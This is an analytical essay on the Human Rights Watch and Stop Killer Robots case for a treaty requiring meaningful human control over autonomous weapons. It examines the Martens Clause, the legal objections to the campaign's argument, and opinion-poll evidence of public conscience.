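# The Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots Case for a Norm of Human Control over Weapons

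## The campaign, the weapons and the Martens Clause

Autonomous weapons, once a person has switched them on, use sensor data to find and attack targets without any further human decision. Since 2012 Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, has pressed governments for a treaty to keep such weapons under human control. Human Rights Watch, which helped to found the coalition, and the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School have supplied much of its legal reasoning. In *Heed the Call* (2018), the two organisations argued that weapons beyond human control would violate the Martens Clause, a provision of the laws of war that appeals to humanity and public conscience. They cited opinion surveys and government statements as evidence of public conscience.

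### Who makes the case

Human Rights Watch investigates abuses and lobbies governments to end them. In *About Us*, Stop Killer Robots credits it with a leading part in the campaigns that led to the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty and the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, and with helping to secure the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. The Harvard clinic does legal research, litigation and treaty work, much of it with law students.

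Others proposed a ban before either organisation did. The political scientist Charli Carpenter noted on the blog Duck of Minerva in November 2012 that some scholars had called for one since at least 2004. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and philosophers, proposed a norm against the weapons in 2010, and the British group Article 36 became the first NGO to suggest an outright ban in April 2012. Carpenter nonetheless called Human Rights Watch's arrival a watershed. In Carpenter's earlier research, whether Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross were involved had best explained which weapons campaigns became prominent.

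*Losing Humanity*, a report by Human Rights Watch and the clinic, prompted Carpenter's post. The report concentrated on the danger to civilians. One reader replied that this focus was a weak foundation because it relied on claims about what machines could never do. The reader suspected that, for the time being, the legal argument would have to rest mostly on the Martens Clause. Six years later, the two organisations published a report devoted to that clause.

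Representatives of seven NGOs set up the coalition at a meeting in New York on 19 October 2012, according to Stop Killer Robots (2013). Human Rights Watch had sent the invitations, as Mary Wareham recalls in *Passing the Baton*. Wareham, its arms advocacy director, then coordinated the coalition until March 2021. The coalition launched publicly in April 2013. It had 140 member organisations in 61 countries around the start of 2020 and has since grown to more than 300 in over 75 countries. Human Rights Watch still sits on the steering committee, alongside Amnesty International, Article 36 and others.

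Bonnie Docherty, who works for both Human Rights Watch and the clinic, drafted the coalition's treaty proposal with the help of Harvard students. Because of these ties, when the same claim appears in papers from all three bodies, the papers are often not independent sources for it.

### From a ban to a treaty in two parts

In 2018 Human Rights Watch and the clinic called for a preemptive ban, one that would take effect before anyone used the weapons, on their development, production and use. They asked governments to agree that November to negotiate the ban and to finish by the end of 2019. They rejected regulation, arguing that limiting the weapons to certain locations would neither keep them from spreading to unscrupulous users nor respect the dignity of the people under attack.

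Today the coalition asks for a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. Stop Killer Robots' *Our policies* calls for bans on systems that do not allow for meaningful human control and on systems that target people, even when those systems are under human control. All other autonomous weapons would remain lawful, subject to rules on design and use. For instance, users would have to understand how the system works and where they are sending it.

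The change dates from November 2019, when the coalition published Docherty's proposal, *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*. It combined a general duty to maintain meaningful human control with prohibitions and "positive obligations" (things states must do to keep the remaining systems under control). Under the proposal, the treaty "could" include a ban on systems that target people. A year later, in its *Convention on Conventional Weapons Policy Brief* (2020), the coalition wrote that states must prohibit them. A version of the coalition's *About us* page from around the start of 2020 still gave the aim as a preemptive ban. By December 2021, Human Rights Watch and the clinic had also adopted the newer formula, in *Crunch Time on Killer Robots*.

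Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks, reported in 2021 that governments were also clearly moving towards a two-tier structure of prohibitions and regulations. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has special standing on the laws of war, had just announced a position with the same structure.

The campaign has kept its central demand, a ban on weapons without meaningful human control. Its new position would also ban some weapons that a human does control, but it openly accepts that states may use other weapons that select their own targets. Evidence that people or governments dislike uncontrolled weapons supports the original ban but does not automatically support banning weapons under human control.

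The word "preemptive" is also dated. In 2018 Human Rights Watch and the clinic could write that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. According to an Associated Press story on ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists were reporting by November 2026 that armed drones able to strike independently had already been used in a few conflict zones, though not widely.

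### What counts as a fully autonomous weapon

A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without meaningful human control. Campaigners also call it a "killer robot", and diplomats call it a "lethal autonomous weapons system". The crew of an ordinary, remotely piloted armed drone may be thousands of miles away, but it watches a video feed and decides on each attack.

Suppose an officer launches a drone over a valley with instructions to destroy tanks. After launch, the drone's software compares what its cameras see with a stored profile and strikes when it finds a match. The officer does not know which vehicle it will hit, or exactly where and when. That makes it an autonomous weapon, but not necessarily a *fully* autonomous one. If the officer has studied the valley, knows what the software is likely to identify as a tank, and has confined the drone to that valley for twenty minutes,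 the campaign might well accept that a human is in control. But if the drone can roam for as long as its fuel lasts, leave the valley, and add trucks to its list of targets without anyone's approval, it is a fully autonomous weapon under the campaign's definition.

Meaningful human control is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends on the mission as well as the machine. In Docherty's proposal, the operator should understand the surroundings and the system and have time to deliberate. The system should be predictable and reliable, pass relevant information to the operator, and allow a person to intervene after activation. Commanders can add control by restricting how long the weapon operates, over what area, and against what kinds of target. Docherty wrote that none of these factors is enough alone, and left open which of them a treaty should require.

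In its *Commentary for the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2020), the coalition explained that it preferred "control" in the phrase "meaningful human control" to "judgment" or "intervention" because it thought those words implied a weaker role for humans. "Meaningful" is meant to exclude control in name only, as when an operator approves every target on a screen without the time or information to refuse. But the adjective sets no threshold, and states have no agreed definition. Two governments can therefore both endorse human control while one means that a person approves each strike and the other means that a commander sets the boundaries of a mission in advance.

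The term "autonomous weapons" is also ambiguous. Human Rights Watch acknowledges in *Killer Robots* that some autonomous weapons have existed for years, within narrow limits on their type, duration, area and surroundings. Anyone who objects to autonomous weapons in this broad sense objects to some equipment already in service, part of which the campaign would regulate rather than ban.

### The Martens Clause

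The modern text of the clause is in article 1(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the protection of civilians under the Geneva Conventions. In cases "not covered by this Protocol or by other international agreements", civilians and fighters "remain under the protection and authority of the principles of international law". Those principles derive from "established custom", "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

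The wording goes back to the Hague Peace Conference of 1899 and to Fyodor Fyodorovich Martens, a Russian diplomat and jurist. Delegates there had reached a stalemate over occupied territory. The great powers wanted a treaty setting out the rights and duties of an occupying army, while the smaller states, which were more likely to be occupied, feared that the proposed rules would protect their people too little. The hardest case was civilians who took up arms against the occupier. As Crawford explains in *The Modern Relevance of the Martens Clause* (2006), the large military powers regarded them as irregulars whom an army could execute, while the smaller states wanted them treated as lawful combatants.

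Martens proposed stating in the preamble that, until states agreed on a fuller code, people whom the new rules did not cover would keep the protection of international law as it resulted from the usages of "civilized nations", the "laws of humanity" and the "requirements of the public conscience". A resistance fighter could at least appeal to that. The standard history treats the clause as a fair compromise, and *The origins, causes and enduring significance of the Martens Clause*, a Russian article in the Red Cross's law journal, describes it as a spontaneous one. Rotem Giladi disagrees in *The Enactment of Irony* (2014), arguing that Martens was advancing occupation rules that suited an expanding Russian empire and using humanitarian language to hide power politics. On either account, the dispute that produced the clause was about occupation, not new weapons.

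Later treaties widened the clause's reach. In 1949 states put it into the articles on withdrawal in all four Geneva Conventions, so that a government that left a convention could not claim to have escaped the law altogether. In 1977 they moved it to the opening article of Additional Protocol I, among the general principles. The ICRC's commentary gives two reasons for this. The first is that no code is ever complete, so a treaty's silence should not count as permission. The second, which matters most to a campaign about robots, is that the principles should go on applying whatever new situations or technology arise.

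Weapons treaties took up the language as well. Human Rights Watch and the clinic find it in the preambles of six agreements, from the 1925 ban on poison gas to the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and note one prominent exception, the Chemical Weapons Convention. Their count is generous because it includes related phrases, such as the "general opinion of the civilized world" in the 1925 text and the "conscience of mankind" in the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. The full formula appears in the Convention on Cluster Munitions and in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which states have held most of their talks on autonomous weapons. A preamble creates no binding rule, but it can guide how the articles after it are read, and every state that negotiates in the CCW has accepted a text that treats humanity and public conscience as relevant.

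The legal weight of the Martens Clause is unclear. The ICRC left it out of its large 2005 study of customary humanitarian law because it was not "developed in sufficient detail". Paulina Rob, writing in Articles of War's *Revisiting Customary IHL Series*, traces the decision to a disagreement among lawyers over what the clause means, which persists.

### Morals, promises and custom

A treaty binds the states that join it, but customary international law can also bind states that have signed nothing. A customary rule forms when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*. A practice without that belief doesn't create a rule. For example, heads of state almost always send condolences after a disaster abroad, but custom doesn't require it, because no government thinks it would break the law by failing to. Nor is belief enough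 without practice, at least on what the ICRC's study calls the "classic" approach. Rob adds that some lawyers would use the Martens Clause to loosen this test for the laws of war, for example by giving more weight to *opinio juris*.

People use the word "norm" for moral norms, political commitments and customary rules, but these are different things. Many people may think it wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill. That is a moral norm, and it can be strong even if no government acts on it. A government makes a political commitment when it announces that it will not acquire such weapons, or joins others in adopting principles, as the CCW states did in 2018 and 2019. It can abandon that commitment with some damage to its reputation but without breaking the law, and the coalition itself dismissed the CCW principles as no more than a guide for discussion. A customary rule would exist only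 if states in general kept human control over their weapons and did so from a sense of legal duty.

### A forum in which one state can block the rest

The CCW dates from 1980. Its parties deal with particular weapons in separate protocols, as they did with blinding lasers in 1995, and the campaign hoped for a similar protocol on fully autonomous weapons. States first discussed the subject there in May 2014 and began formal talks in 2017. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so in practice any one of them can block a proposal the others support.

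Human Rights Watch (2022) complained that major military powers had repeatedly blocked calls for a binding instrument that most participating states favoured. In November 2026, for example, Russia prevented formal negotiations for an entire week, and the other delegations had to continue informally, as Stanciuc reported in *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (2026).

The lack of a CCW protocol is thus poor evidence that most governments oppose one. It also leaves fully autonomous weapons without a treaty of their own, and the campaign relies on that gap when it invokes the Martens Clause. Human Rights Watch has responded to the deadlock by urging willing states to negotiate elsewhere, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions. Such a treaty would not need Russia's consent, but it would not bind Russia or any other military power that stayed out. A customary rule might bind them,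 so whether one is forming matters a great deal to the campaign.

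## The legal argument of "Heed the Call" and the case against it

*Heed the Call* does not try to prove that a customary ban on fully autonomous weapons exists. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic set custom aside because it applies with or without the Martens Clause. They argue instead from humanity and public conscience:

1. No treaty deals specifically with fully autonomous weapons. General rules apply to them, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters, but the drafters of those rules did not have such weapons in mind.
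2. The Martens Clause applies where treaties leave a gap, so states must judge the weapons by the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience.
3. The weapons would contravene the principles of humanity, because machines lack compassion and legal and ethical judgment and cannot respect human dignity.
4. The weapons would contravene the dictates of public conscience, as the opinions of the public, experts and governments show.
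5. States should therefore adopt a treaty that bans their development, production and use.

"Heed the Call" makes its claim more strongly in the summary than in the chapters. The summary says that the weapons "would contravene both prongs" of the Martens Clause, while the chapters say that they would "face significant challenges" in treating people humanely and would "raise serious concerns". The two organisations take no side on the clause's legal force. They write that it at least gives states factors to consider, and that a treaty would remove any uncertainty.

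Their publicity was less consistent. The press release, Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Fail Key Moral, Legal Test* (2018), said that the weapons "would violate" the clause. A day later Bonnie Docherty, the lead author, wrote in Human Rights Watch's *Why We Need a Pre-emptive Ban on Killer Robots* (2018) that the clause creates a legal duty to *consider* the moral implications of new technology. This claim is much weaker, because a government could consider the implications, disagree with Docherty and build the weapon. The most defensible version of the argument is that the law requires states to take moral doubts seriously, and that the doubts here are grave enough to justify a ban. Many of the legal objections target the bolder claim that the weapons are already illegal.

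### The argument from humanity

Human Rights Watch and the clinic derive two requirements from the principles of humanity: to treat people humanely, and to respect their lives and dignity. Humane treatment requires compassion, which motivates a soldier to spare people, and judgment, which enables the soldier to do so. According to the jurist Jean Pictet, a soldier should capture an enemy rather than wound him, and wound him rather than kill him. People have a reason to follow this rule because they have felt pain themselves, which a machine has not. "Heed the Call" quotes the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey, who asks how robots could empathise with distress they cannot experience. Sharkey had also reviewed attempts to program ethics into robots and found that they worked only in constrained environments.

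Respect for life means killing as little as possible. A commander may not launch an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and the usual test is what a reasonable military commander would have done. The two organisations argue that reasonableness has an ethical side, and that no programmer can foresee every case a battlefield will produce. They add that machines lack the resistance to killing that most people have. Dave Grossman, a retired US Army Ranger who studied this resistance, wrote that soldiers will often die before they overcome it.

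"Heed the Call" argues that respect for human dignity depends on how the decision to kill is made. Whoever takes a life must understand what it is worth and what its loss means. Software cannot understand this, so it treats its targets as objects, or as "zeros and ones" in the words of Christof Heyns, who was then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. On this view, an autonomous weapon that never hit a civilian would still violate the dignity of the soldiers it killed.

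### What better technology would change

The premise about judgment is the most vulnerable to technical progress. In 2018 the two organisations described weapons running on "pre-programmed algorithms, which do not work well in complex and unpredictable situations". Today's leading AI systems learn from data instead of following a rule written for each case, and they can work for hours on unfamiliar problems without a person's help. The argument that programmers cannot foresee everything is therefore much weaker. It remains uncertain whether a drone's software can judge people's intentions well enough when its sensor data is poor and an enemy is trying to fool it, and AI's success with text and code is weak evidence that it can.

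Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) partly adjusts to this. It refers to systems that developers have "pre-programmed or trained", and it qualifies one claim about misreading threats with the words "at least at this point". But the report still considers it implausible that machines could ever carry out the tasks that the right to life requires. Some of its evidence comes from targeting software already in use. For example, tools that locate people through their mobile phones cannot establish for certain who is carrying the phone. This is a real weakness, but a human officer who relies on the same data has the same problem.

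The argument from compassion is harder to assess. If a machine recognised surrender more reliably than frightened conscripts do, its lack of feeling would not harm the soldiers who surrendered. The argument is strongest where the law permits a killing and a human holds back anyway, because reluctance to kill then protects people more than the law requires. Yet designers could also build in limits stricter than the law's. The 2018 report acknowledges that soldiers feel rage and fear as well as mercy, but it does not measure whether mercy saves more people than rage kills.

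Only the dignity objection would still apply if the technology were perfect. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2025 that this objection would stand even if the weapons made no errors. The case for a permanent ban therefore depends on dignity far more than the five steps suggest.

### Does a machine offend dignity more than a shell does?

The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher doubted the dignity argument in *Are Autonomous Weapons Systems a Threat to Human Dignity?* (2016). He argued that it makes little difference to people under bombardment whether the aircraft above them has a pilot. The US delegation argued in its statement to the *CCW Informal Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2015) that armed conflict does violence to human dignity whatever the weapon. Sharkey, on whom *Heed the Call* relied, later concluded in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Killer Robots and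 Human Dignity* (2019) that autonomous weapons can offend dignity in several ways but are not unique in this, and that their opponents should not rely exclusively on dignity.

The campaign could reasonably reply that process can matter apart from outcome, since a court that convicted people by tossing a coin would wrong even the guilty. It could add that if existing weapons also offend dignity, that hardly excuses a new one that does the same.

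A legal argument has to separate the weapons it condemns from those it allows. An artillery crew that shells an enemy position may know nothing about the individuals there, and the law often permits the attack. But the crew chose that position at that moment, whereas an officer who releases a roaming drone may have chosen neither the place nor the time of the strike. The difference is in how specific the human choice was, which is a matter of degree. This difference supports a requirement of human control, which Docherty (2018), in *Banning 'Killer Robots'*, called effectively the same as prohibiting weapons that lack it. It does not show that every attack must involve someone who contemplates the worth of each victim, a requirement that ordinary artillery would not meet.

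The dignity argument also has little relevance to a system that shoots down incoming missiles. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) suggested that ethical concerns might rule out autonomous weapons aimed at people, and might limit those aimed at objects according to the danger to human life. The campaign's current demand for a ban on targeting people fits this reasoning better than its 2018 demand did.

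### Three readings of the Martens Clause

Suppose that the weapons do offend humanity. Whether that makes them unlawful depends on which of three readings of the clause is right.

On the narrow reading, the clause means that customary law still applies where no treaty does. Britain took this position before the International Court of Justice in the 1990s, during proceedings on nuclear weapons. It accepted that the weapons were not lawful merely because no treaty banned them, but insisted that anyone who thought them unlawful must identify a customary rule against them. If that is right, opponents of autonomous weapons must also identify such a rule, and showing that the weapons are inhumane or unpopular is not enough.

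The broad reading of the Martens Clause makes humanity and public conscience independent sources of law. A US tribunal at Nuremberg leaned toward this reading in 1948 when it called the clause a "legal yardstick" for cases that specific provisions do not cover, and human rights organisations have often preferred it. If this reading is correct, and if the campaign is right that fully autonomous weapons violate the principles of humanity, these weapons are already illegal and a treaty would only confirm that.

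The jurist Antonio Cassese took a middle course. He argued that where a rule is in doubt, lawyers should use the clause to interpret it in line with humanity and public conscience. The clause alone would not make any weapon illegal. But lawyers can dispute, for example, whether the rule against attacks that cause excessive civilian harm requires a person to judge what is excessive. Cassese's approach would favour requiring a person to make that judgment, which would restrict many autonomous attacks without banning a weapon.

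Human Rights Watch and the clinic object that the narrow reading makes two of the clause's three terms redundant, when interpreters should give every term a meaning. Judge Shahabuddeen of the International Court had similarly complained that if the clause merely reminds states of rules that exist outside it, it is hard to see what rule it lays down. This is a good objection to the narrow reading, but it does not establish the broad one, because Cassese's reading also gives all three terms a meaning.

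### What the International Court decided in 1996

The International Court of Justice (1996) gave the UN General Assembly an advisory opinion on whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The court treated the Martens Clause as customary law, binding on all states, and cited it as an affirmation that humanitarian law applies to nuclear weapons. *Heed the Call* quotes the court's description of the clause as "an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology".

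The outcome helps the campaign less. By eleven votes to three, the judges found no comprehensive and universal ban on nuclear weapons in either treaty or custom. After a seven-to-seven split, decided by the president's casting vote, the court found that using the weapons would *generally* break the law of armed conflict, but said it could not determine whether this was so when a state's survival was at stake. It based the general finding mainly on established rules against indiscriminate attacks and unnecessary suffering, and did not use public conscience to create a prohibition. Judge Shahabuddeen, who would have gone further, dissented. *The Martens Clause and the Laws of Armed Conflict* (Ticehurst, 1997) reports that he took General Assembly resolutions as evidence that the public conscience rejected nuclear weapons in all circumstances.

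The comparison is imperfect, because states had followed a policy of nuclear deterrence for decades, and the court said it could not ignore that. Still, if a weapon could be banned on grounds of humanity and conscience alone, nuclear weapons were an obvious candidate, and the majority did not find them unlawful on that basis.

### The case that nothing bans them yet

The United States applied the narrow reading to autonomous weapons in 2015. Its delegation denied that the Martens Clause by itself outlaws specific weapons, let alone ones that do not yet exist. It argued that a weapon is lawful unless a rule forbids it, and that nobody could say customary law prohibited autonomous weapons while states disagreed so widely about what they were. The point about weapons that do not yet exist is weaker now, but the rest of the argument does not depend on it.

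The US delegation called the clause "germane" to autonomy and said that humanity and public conscience might, with time and practice, indicate emerging norms. It thus accepted that moral objections could help to produce law, which its critics sometimes overlook, but denied that they had already done so.

Another objection to the broad reading comes from the British lawyer Christopher Greenwood, who thought public conscience too vague to support a separate rule of law. *Ethics as a source of law* (2017), an essay by the philosopher Robert Sparrow on an ICRC blog, offers a way around this. Sparrow distinguishes "the conscience of the public", which is only the sum of people's opinions, from "the public conscience", which is what people conclude after open and inclusive debate. Participants in such a debate have to give reasons that could persuade others, which pushes them beyond narrow self-interest.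 The debate's conclusions could then carry moral weight that a sum of opinions lacks, and provide a route from ethics into law.

Sparrow, a founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, opposes the weapons but did not claim that the debate had already ruled them out. The proposal is also hard to put into practice, because somebody has to decide when a worldwide debate has been inclusive enough and what it concluded, and governments that dislike the answer can always say the debate isn't over.

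### Is there a gap for the clause to fill?

Michael Schmitt, a former US Air Force lawyer, disputed the premise that treaties leave a gap. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), a reply to *Losing Humanity*, he argued that treaties already cover these weapons thoroughly. Armies must distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions in every attack, whatever weapon they use. Schmitt thought it very unlikely that a weapon could obey all these rules and still violate the Martens Clause.

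Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher also argued in *'Out of the Loop'* (2013) that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves. Even a system that cannot tell a civilian from a soldier might lawfully attack tanks in an empty desert. If so, the law should deal with bad uses, because a ban on the whole class would also forbid lawful ones.

Human Rights Watch and the clinic answer that general principles, and the existing treaties on landmines, cluster munitions and incendiary weapons, are not *specific* law on autonomous weapons. That answer seems hasty, because if a case counted as "not covered" whenever a weapon lacked its own treaty, the clause would apply to every new rifle. But Schmitt's argument is also incomplete. The general rules deal mostly with what an attack does, and they do not expressly settle whether a person must make the decision. The law therefore has a gap on human control,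 though a narrower one than the campaign describes.

The two organisations object to using the weapons even in an empty desert, but there they rely instead on dignity and the risk that the weapons will spread, adding that civilian property may be present even if civilians are not. The worry about spread is serious, but it is a prediction about policy and does not depend on what the Martens Clause means.

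Another objection is that by demanding a new law, campaigners admit that they do not have one. The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly about a 1961 General Assembly resolution against nuclear weapons. The Assembly had applied general rules to those weapons, and the court inferred that the Assembly knew of no specific ban it could have cited instead. This objection weakens the claim that autonomous weapons are already illegal. It does much less harm to *Heed the Call*, which leaves the clause's force open and asks for a treaty to end the doubt. People who believe that a rule exists may also sensibly want it in writing when powerful states deny it.

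### The precedent of blinding lasers

In October 1995 the CCW states banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. Human Rights Watch and the clinic cite the ban as proof that states will act early against a weapon that offends humanity and public conscience. Experts at ICRC meetings had called such weapons "socially unacceptable", and an ICRC lawyer urged states to take the Martens Clause into account. The ICRC ran a publicity campaign with photographs of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War.

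The episode shows that a preemptive ban is possible, but it is weaker evidence that the clause produced one. Most of those quoted are from the ICRC, UN agencies and NGOs, and Chile is the only government. States made the lasers illegal by writing a protocol. The one text that uses the clause's full language against the lasers, a European Parliament resolution, dates from December 1995, two months after states adopted the ban.

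The laser ban also covered only one kind of device, and armies kept their laser rangefinders and target designators. Designers can add autonomy to drones, ships, missiles and guns, and many armies want it. In a footnote, the two organisations agree that autonomous weapons are a broad class and say that this makes a ban more pressing. This breadth may make a ban more desirable, but it also gives states more to lose by agreeing to one.

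Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer develop this criticism in *How (Not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021). They argue that the campaign modelled its strategy on those against blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions, although autonomy has much less clear boundaries than those weapons. The campaign's move to a treaty that bans some systems and regulates others partly answers this criticism. That treaty would also resemble the 1995 protocol less closely.

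### The move to human rights law

*A Hazard to Human Rights*, by Human Rights Watch and the clinic, relies on human rights law instead. It argues that autonomous weapons would infringe the rights to life, peaceful assembly, privacy and a remedy, and the principles of dignity and non-discrimination. It cites the Martens Clause only as supporting evidence that humanitarian law also protects dignity.

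Basing the case on human rights law avoids much of the dispute over the Martens Clause. The right to life, for example, is protected by the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a binding treaty, so nobody has to show that public conscience can create law. Human rights law also extends the case to policing, which the laws of war do not govern outside armed conflict. Police may use lethal force only when it is necessary, proportionate and a last resort to protect life. An officer can often persuade a man with a knife to put it down, and the two organisations see little prospect at present of a machine that could do the same.

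The report also adds harms that *Heed the Call* barely discussed. Training weapons that learn from data may require mass surveillance, and the weapons may make more mistakes about some groups than others. The report cites a test of three commercial systems for recognising gender. All three had error rates of at most 0.8 per cent for light-skinned men, but two had error rates above 34 per cent for darker-skinned women. A remedy may also be hard to obtain, because prosecutors would struggle to hold an operator criminally liable for the unpredictable actions of an opaque system.

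The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the Covenant, has given the argument some support. In 2019 it said that states should not develop or operate autonomous weapons lacking human compassion and judgment unless they establish that using them conforms with the right to life. This condition allows a government to try to justify such weapons, but in 2020 the committee said that police must never use fully autonomous weapons at protests.

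The right to life adds less to the argument in war. It forbids arbitrary killing, but in armed conflict lawyers judge what is arbitrary mainly by humanitarian law. The argument therefore returns to the rules on civilians and excessive harm that Schmitt thought sufficient, and to the same dispute about what machines can learn to do.

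## What the opinion polls show about public conscience

*Heed the Call* argues that fully autonomous weapons offend both the principles of humanity and the public conscience. The second claim is partly about what people think, so opinion polls can help test it. If most people found the weapons acceptable, the campaign could still object on grounds of humanity, but it could hardly claim that the public conscience was on its side.

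Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic wrote in 2018 that polls "by themselves, are not sufficient measures of the public conscience", because answers depend partly on the question and may not reflect moral thought. They gave more weight to experts, who have usually considered the subject for longer. The coalition has nonetheless commissioned three large polls since then and publicised each as a reason to negotiate a treaty.

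### What people told the pollsters

The market research company Ipsos has run three online surveys about fully autonomous weapons. It ran the first in January 2017. It ran the other two for the Stop Killer Robots campaign and published them in *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of…* (2019) and *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021).

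| Survey dates | Countries | Adults | Opposed | In support | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 25 | 11,500 | 56% | 24% | 19% |
| November–December 2018 | 26 | 18,795 | 61% | 22% | 17% |
| November 2020–January 2021 | 28 | 20,505 | 61% | 21% | 17% |

Respondents read that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of lethal autonomous weapons systems, and that these, unlike current drones, would select and attack targets "without human intervention". Pollsters asked them how they felt about the use of these weapons in war.

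In the latest survey, opponents outnumbered supporters in every country but India. The coalition's *Opposition to killer robots remains strong* gives the national figures and puts overall opposition at 62 per cent. The table compares some of the national figures with the 2018 results.

| Country | Opposed, 2018 | Opposed, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 71% | 76% |
| Turkey | 78% | 73% |
| Russia | 59% | 58% |
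| Britain | 54% | 56% |
| United States | 52% | 55% |
| China | 60% | 53% |
| Israel | 41% | 53% |
| France | 59% | 47% |
| India | 37% | 36% |

Majorities in Russia, Britain, the United States, China and Israel opposed weapons that their own armed forces might want, but in India 56 per cent supported such weapons.

Ipsos also let opponents choose several concerns from a list. In the latest survey, 66 per cent of them agreed that the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. 53 per cent worried that the weapons would be unaccountable, 42 per cent that they would malfunction, and 24 per cent that they would be illegal. Ipsos asked only opponents this question, so those who chose the moral reason were about 40 per cent of everyone surveyed.

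In October 2019, YouGov ran a survey for the campaign in ten European countries, asking whether the respondent's country should work towards an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons systems. According to Human Rights Watch (2019), 73 per cent said yes and 13 per cent said no. Support ranged from 60 per cent in Finland to 81 per cent in Ireland. This is the most direct evidence of support for a ban, because a question about use in war does not measure whether people want a treaty, but it comes only from Europe.

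*Heed the Call* cites two older surveys. In the first, reported in Carpenter's *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (2013), YouGov questioned 1,000 Americans and found that 55 per cent opposed the trend towards using such weapons and 53 per cent supported the campaign to ban them. Opposition was highest among active-duty troops, at 73 per cent, a figure the campaign values because soldiers know what war involves. But a sample of 1,000 adults would ordinarily include only a handful of serving troops. In 2015 the Open Roboethics initiative, a group that studies robot ethics, surveyed just over 1,000 people and found that 56 per cent opposed developing and using the weapons. Its respondents came from 54 countries, an average of about 20 from each, which is too few to show what people in any one country thought.

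### How much the averages can bear

In its press release on the 2018 survey, Human Rights Watch first said that people opposed developing the weapons, and only later that Ipsos had asked about using them. The difference matters because the campaign wanted to ban both, and someone who thinks it wrong to use a weapon may still want their country to develop it as a deterrent, as many people do with nuclear weapons.

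The Ipsos question also covered more weapons than the campaign now wants to ban. It described weapons that attack "without human intervention" and did not mention meaningful human control. A respondent who opposed such weapons may have been objecting to a system that the coalition's proposed treaty would only regulate.

Mary Wareham, then the coalition's coordinator, took the rise from 56 to 61 per cent as a sign that public sentiment was hardening. The two surveys covered different sets of countries, but this probably matters little, because the 2018 average is still 61 without Colombia, Israel and the Netherlands, which Ipsos added that year. The larger problem is that the national figures are erratic. Opposition rose by 24 points in China and 21 in Turkey, which together account for about two of the five points in the overall rise. In France it went from about 46 per cent to 59 and then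 back to 47. Such swings probably owe more to sampling, or to small changes in wording, than to changes of opinion. Human Rights Watch said the question had been "slightly" revised in 2018, whereas Ipsos later said all three surveys used the same text. The overall figure did not rise again in the next survey.

The 61 per cent opposition in the 2018 survey is an average of countries, in which Hungary counts as much as China. Weighting the countries by their approximate total populations for 2018 lowers opposition to between 52 and 53 per cent and raises support from 22 per cent to about a third. Neither method is obviously right. Counting countries equally resembles the way states make law, but a claim about the conscience of humanity should presumably give each person the same weight.

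India and China make up more than three-fifths of that weighted figure, and Ipsos warned that its samples in both countries were wealthier and better connected than the general population. The same was true of its samples in eight other countries in 2018, including Russia, Brazil and Turkey. This could bias the result in either direction, since the list includes both the country most in favour of the weapons and the country most opposed to them. South Africa was the only African country in the survey.

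Despite these problems, the polls still support the finding that, in the years up to 2021, more people disliked the idea of autonomous weapons than liked it in most of the countries surveyed. They don't establish that opposition was growing, or that a large majority of humanity shared it.

### Whether people would change their minds

People who have never thought about autonomous weapons may give pollsters a first impression, so political scientists have tested how people respond when they learn more about the circumstances. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz found that Americans' opposition weakened when the weapons were more effective than the alternatives or would protect US troops. Popular culture may also influence opinion. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter reported in 2018 that Americans who had seen more films about frightening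 armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons.

*Algorithmic Aversion?*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, reports the most detailed experiment. In June 2022 the researchers asked 999 Americans to imagine a UN-mandated operation against the armed group Boko Haram in Nigeria. A commander wanted to strike a suspected training camp in a village and could send either a drone with a remote human pilot or one whose software chose the target. The researchers varied what they told participants about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents.

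Only 7 per cent of people preferred the autonomous drone when they had no information about risk. The share roughly doubled when people learned that both drones were equally likely to make a mistake. When the piloted drone was slightly more likely to make one, the odds of choosing the autonomous drone rose another tenfold, which implies that about six in ten people preferred it. Making the piloted drone much more likely to make a mistake had no significant further effect.

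Much of the initial aversion therefore came from a belief that autonomous weapons are less accurate. In a separate survey, 300 Americans guessed that an autonomous drone would misidentify its target about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for a piloted one. If autonomous weapons prove more accurate than people, much of the public opposition may disappear.

But roughly a third of respondents chose the human pilot even when that put civilians in greater danger. Some may not have believed the figures. Others probably believe, as the campaign says the public does, that a machine should not decide to kill however well it performs. This moral objection was about as common in other surveys. About 40 per cent of all Ipsos respondents chose it, and 34 per cent of the Open Roboethics sample rejected the weapons because humans should always make life-and-death decisions.

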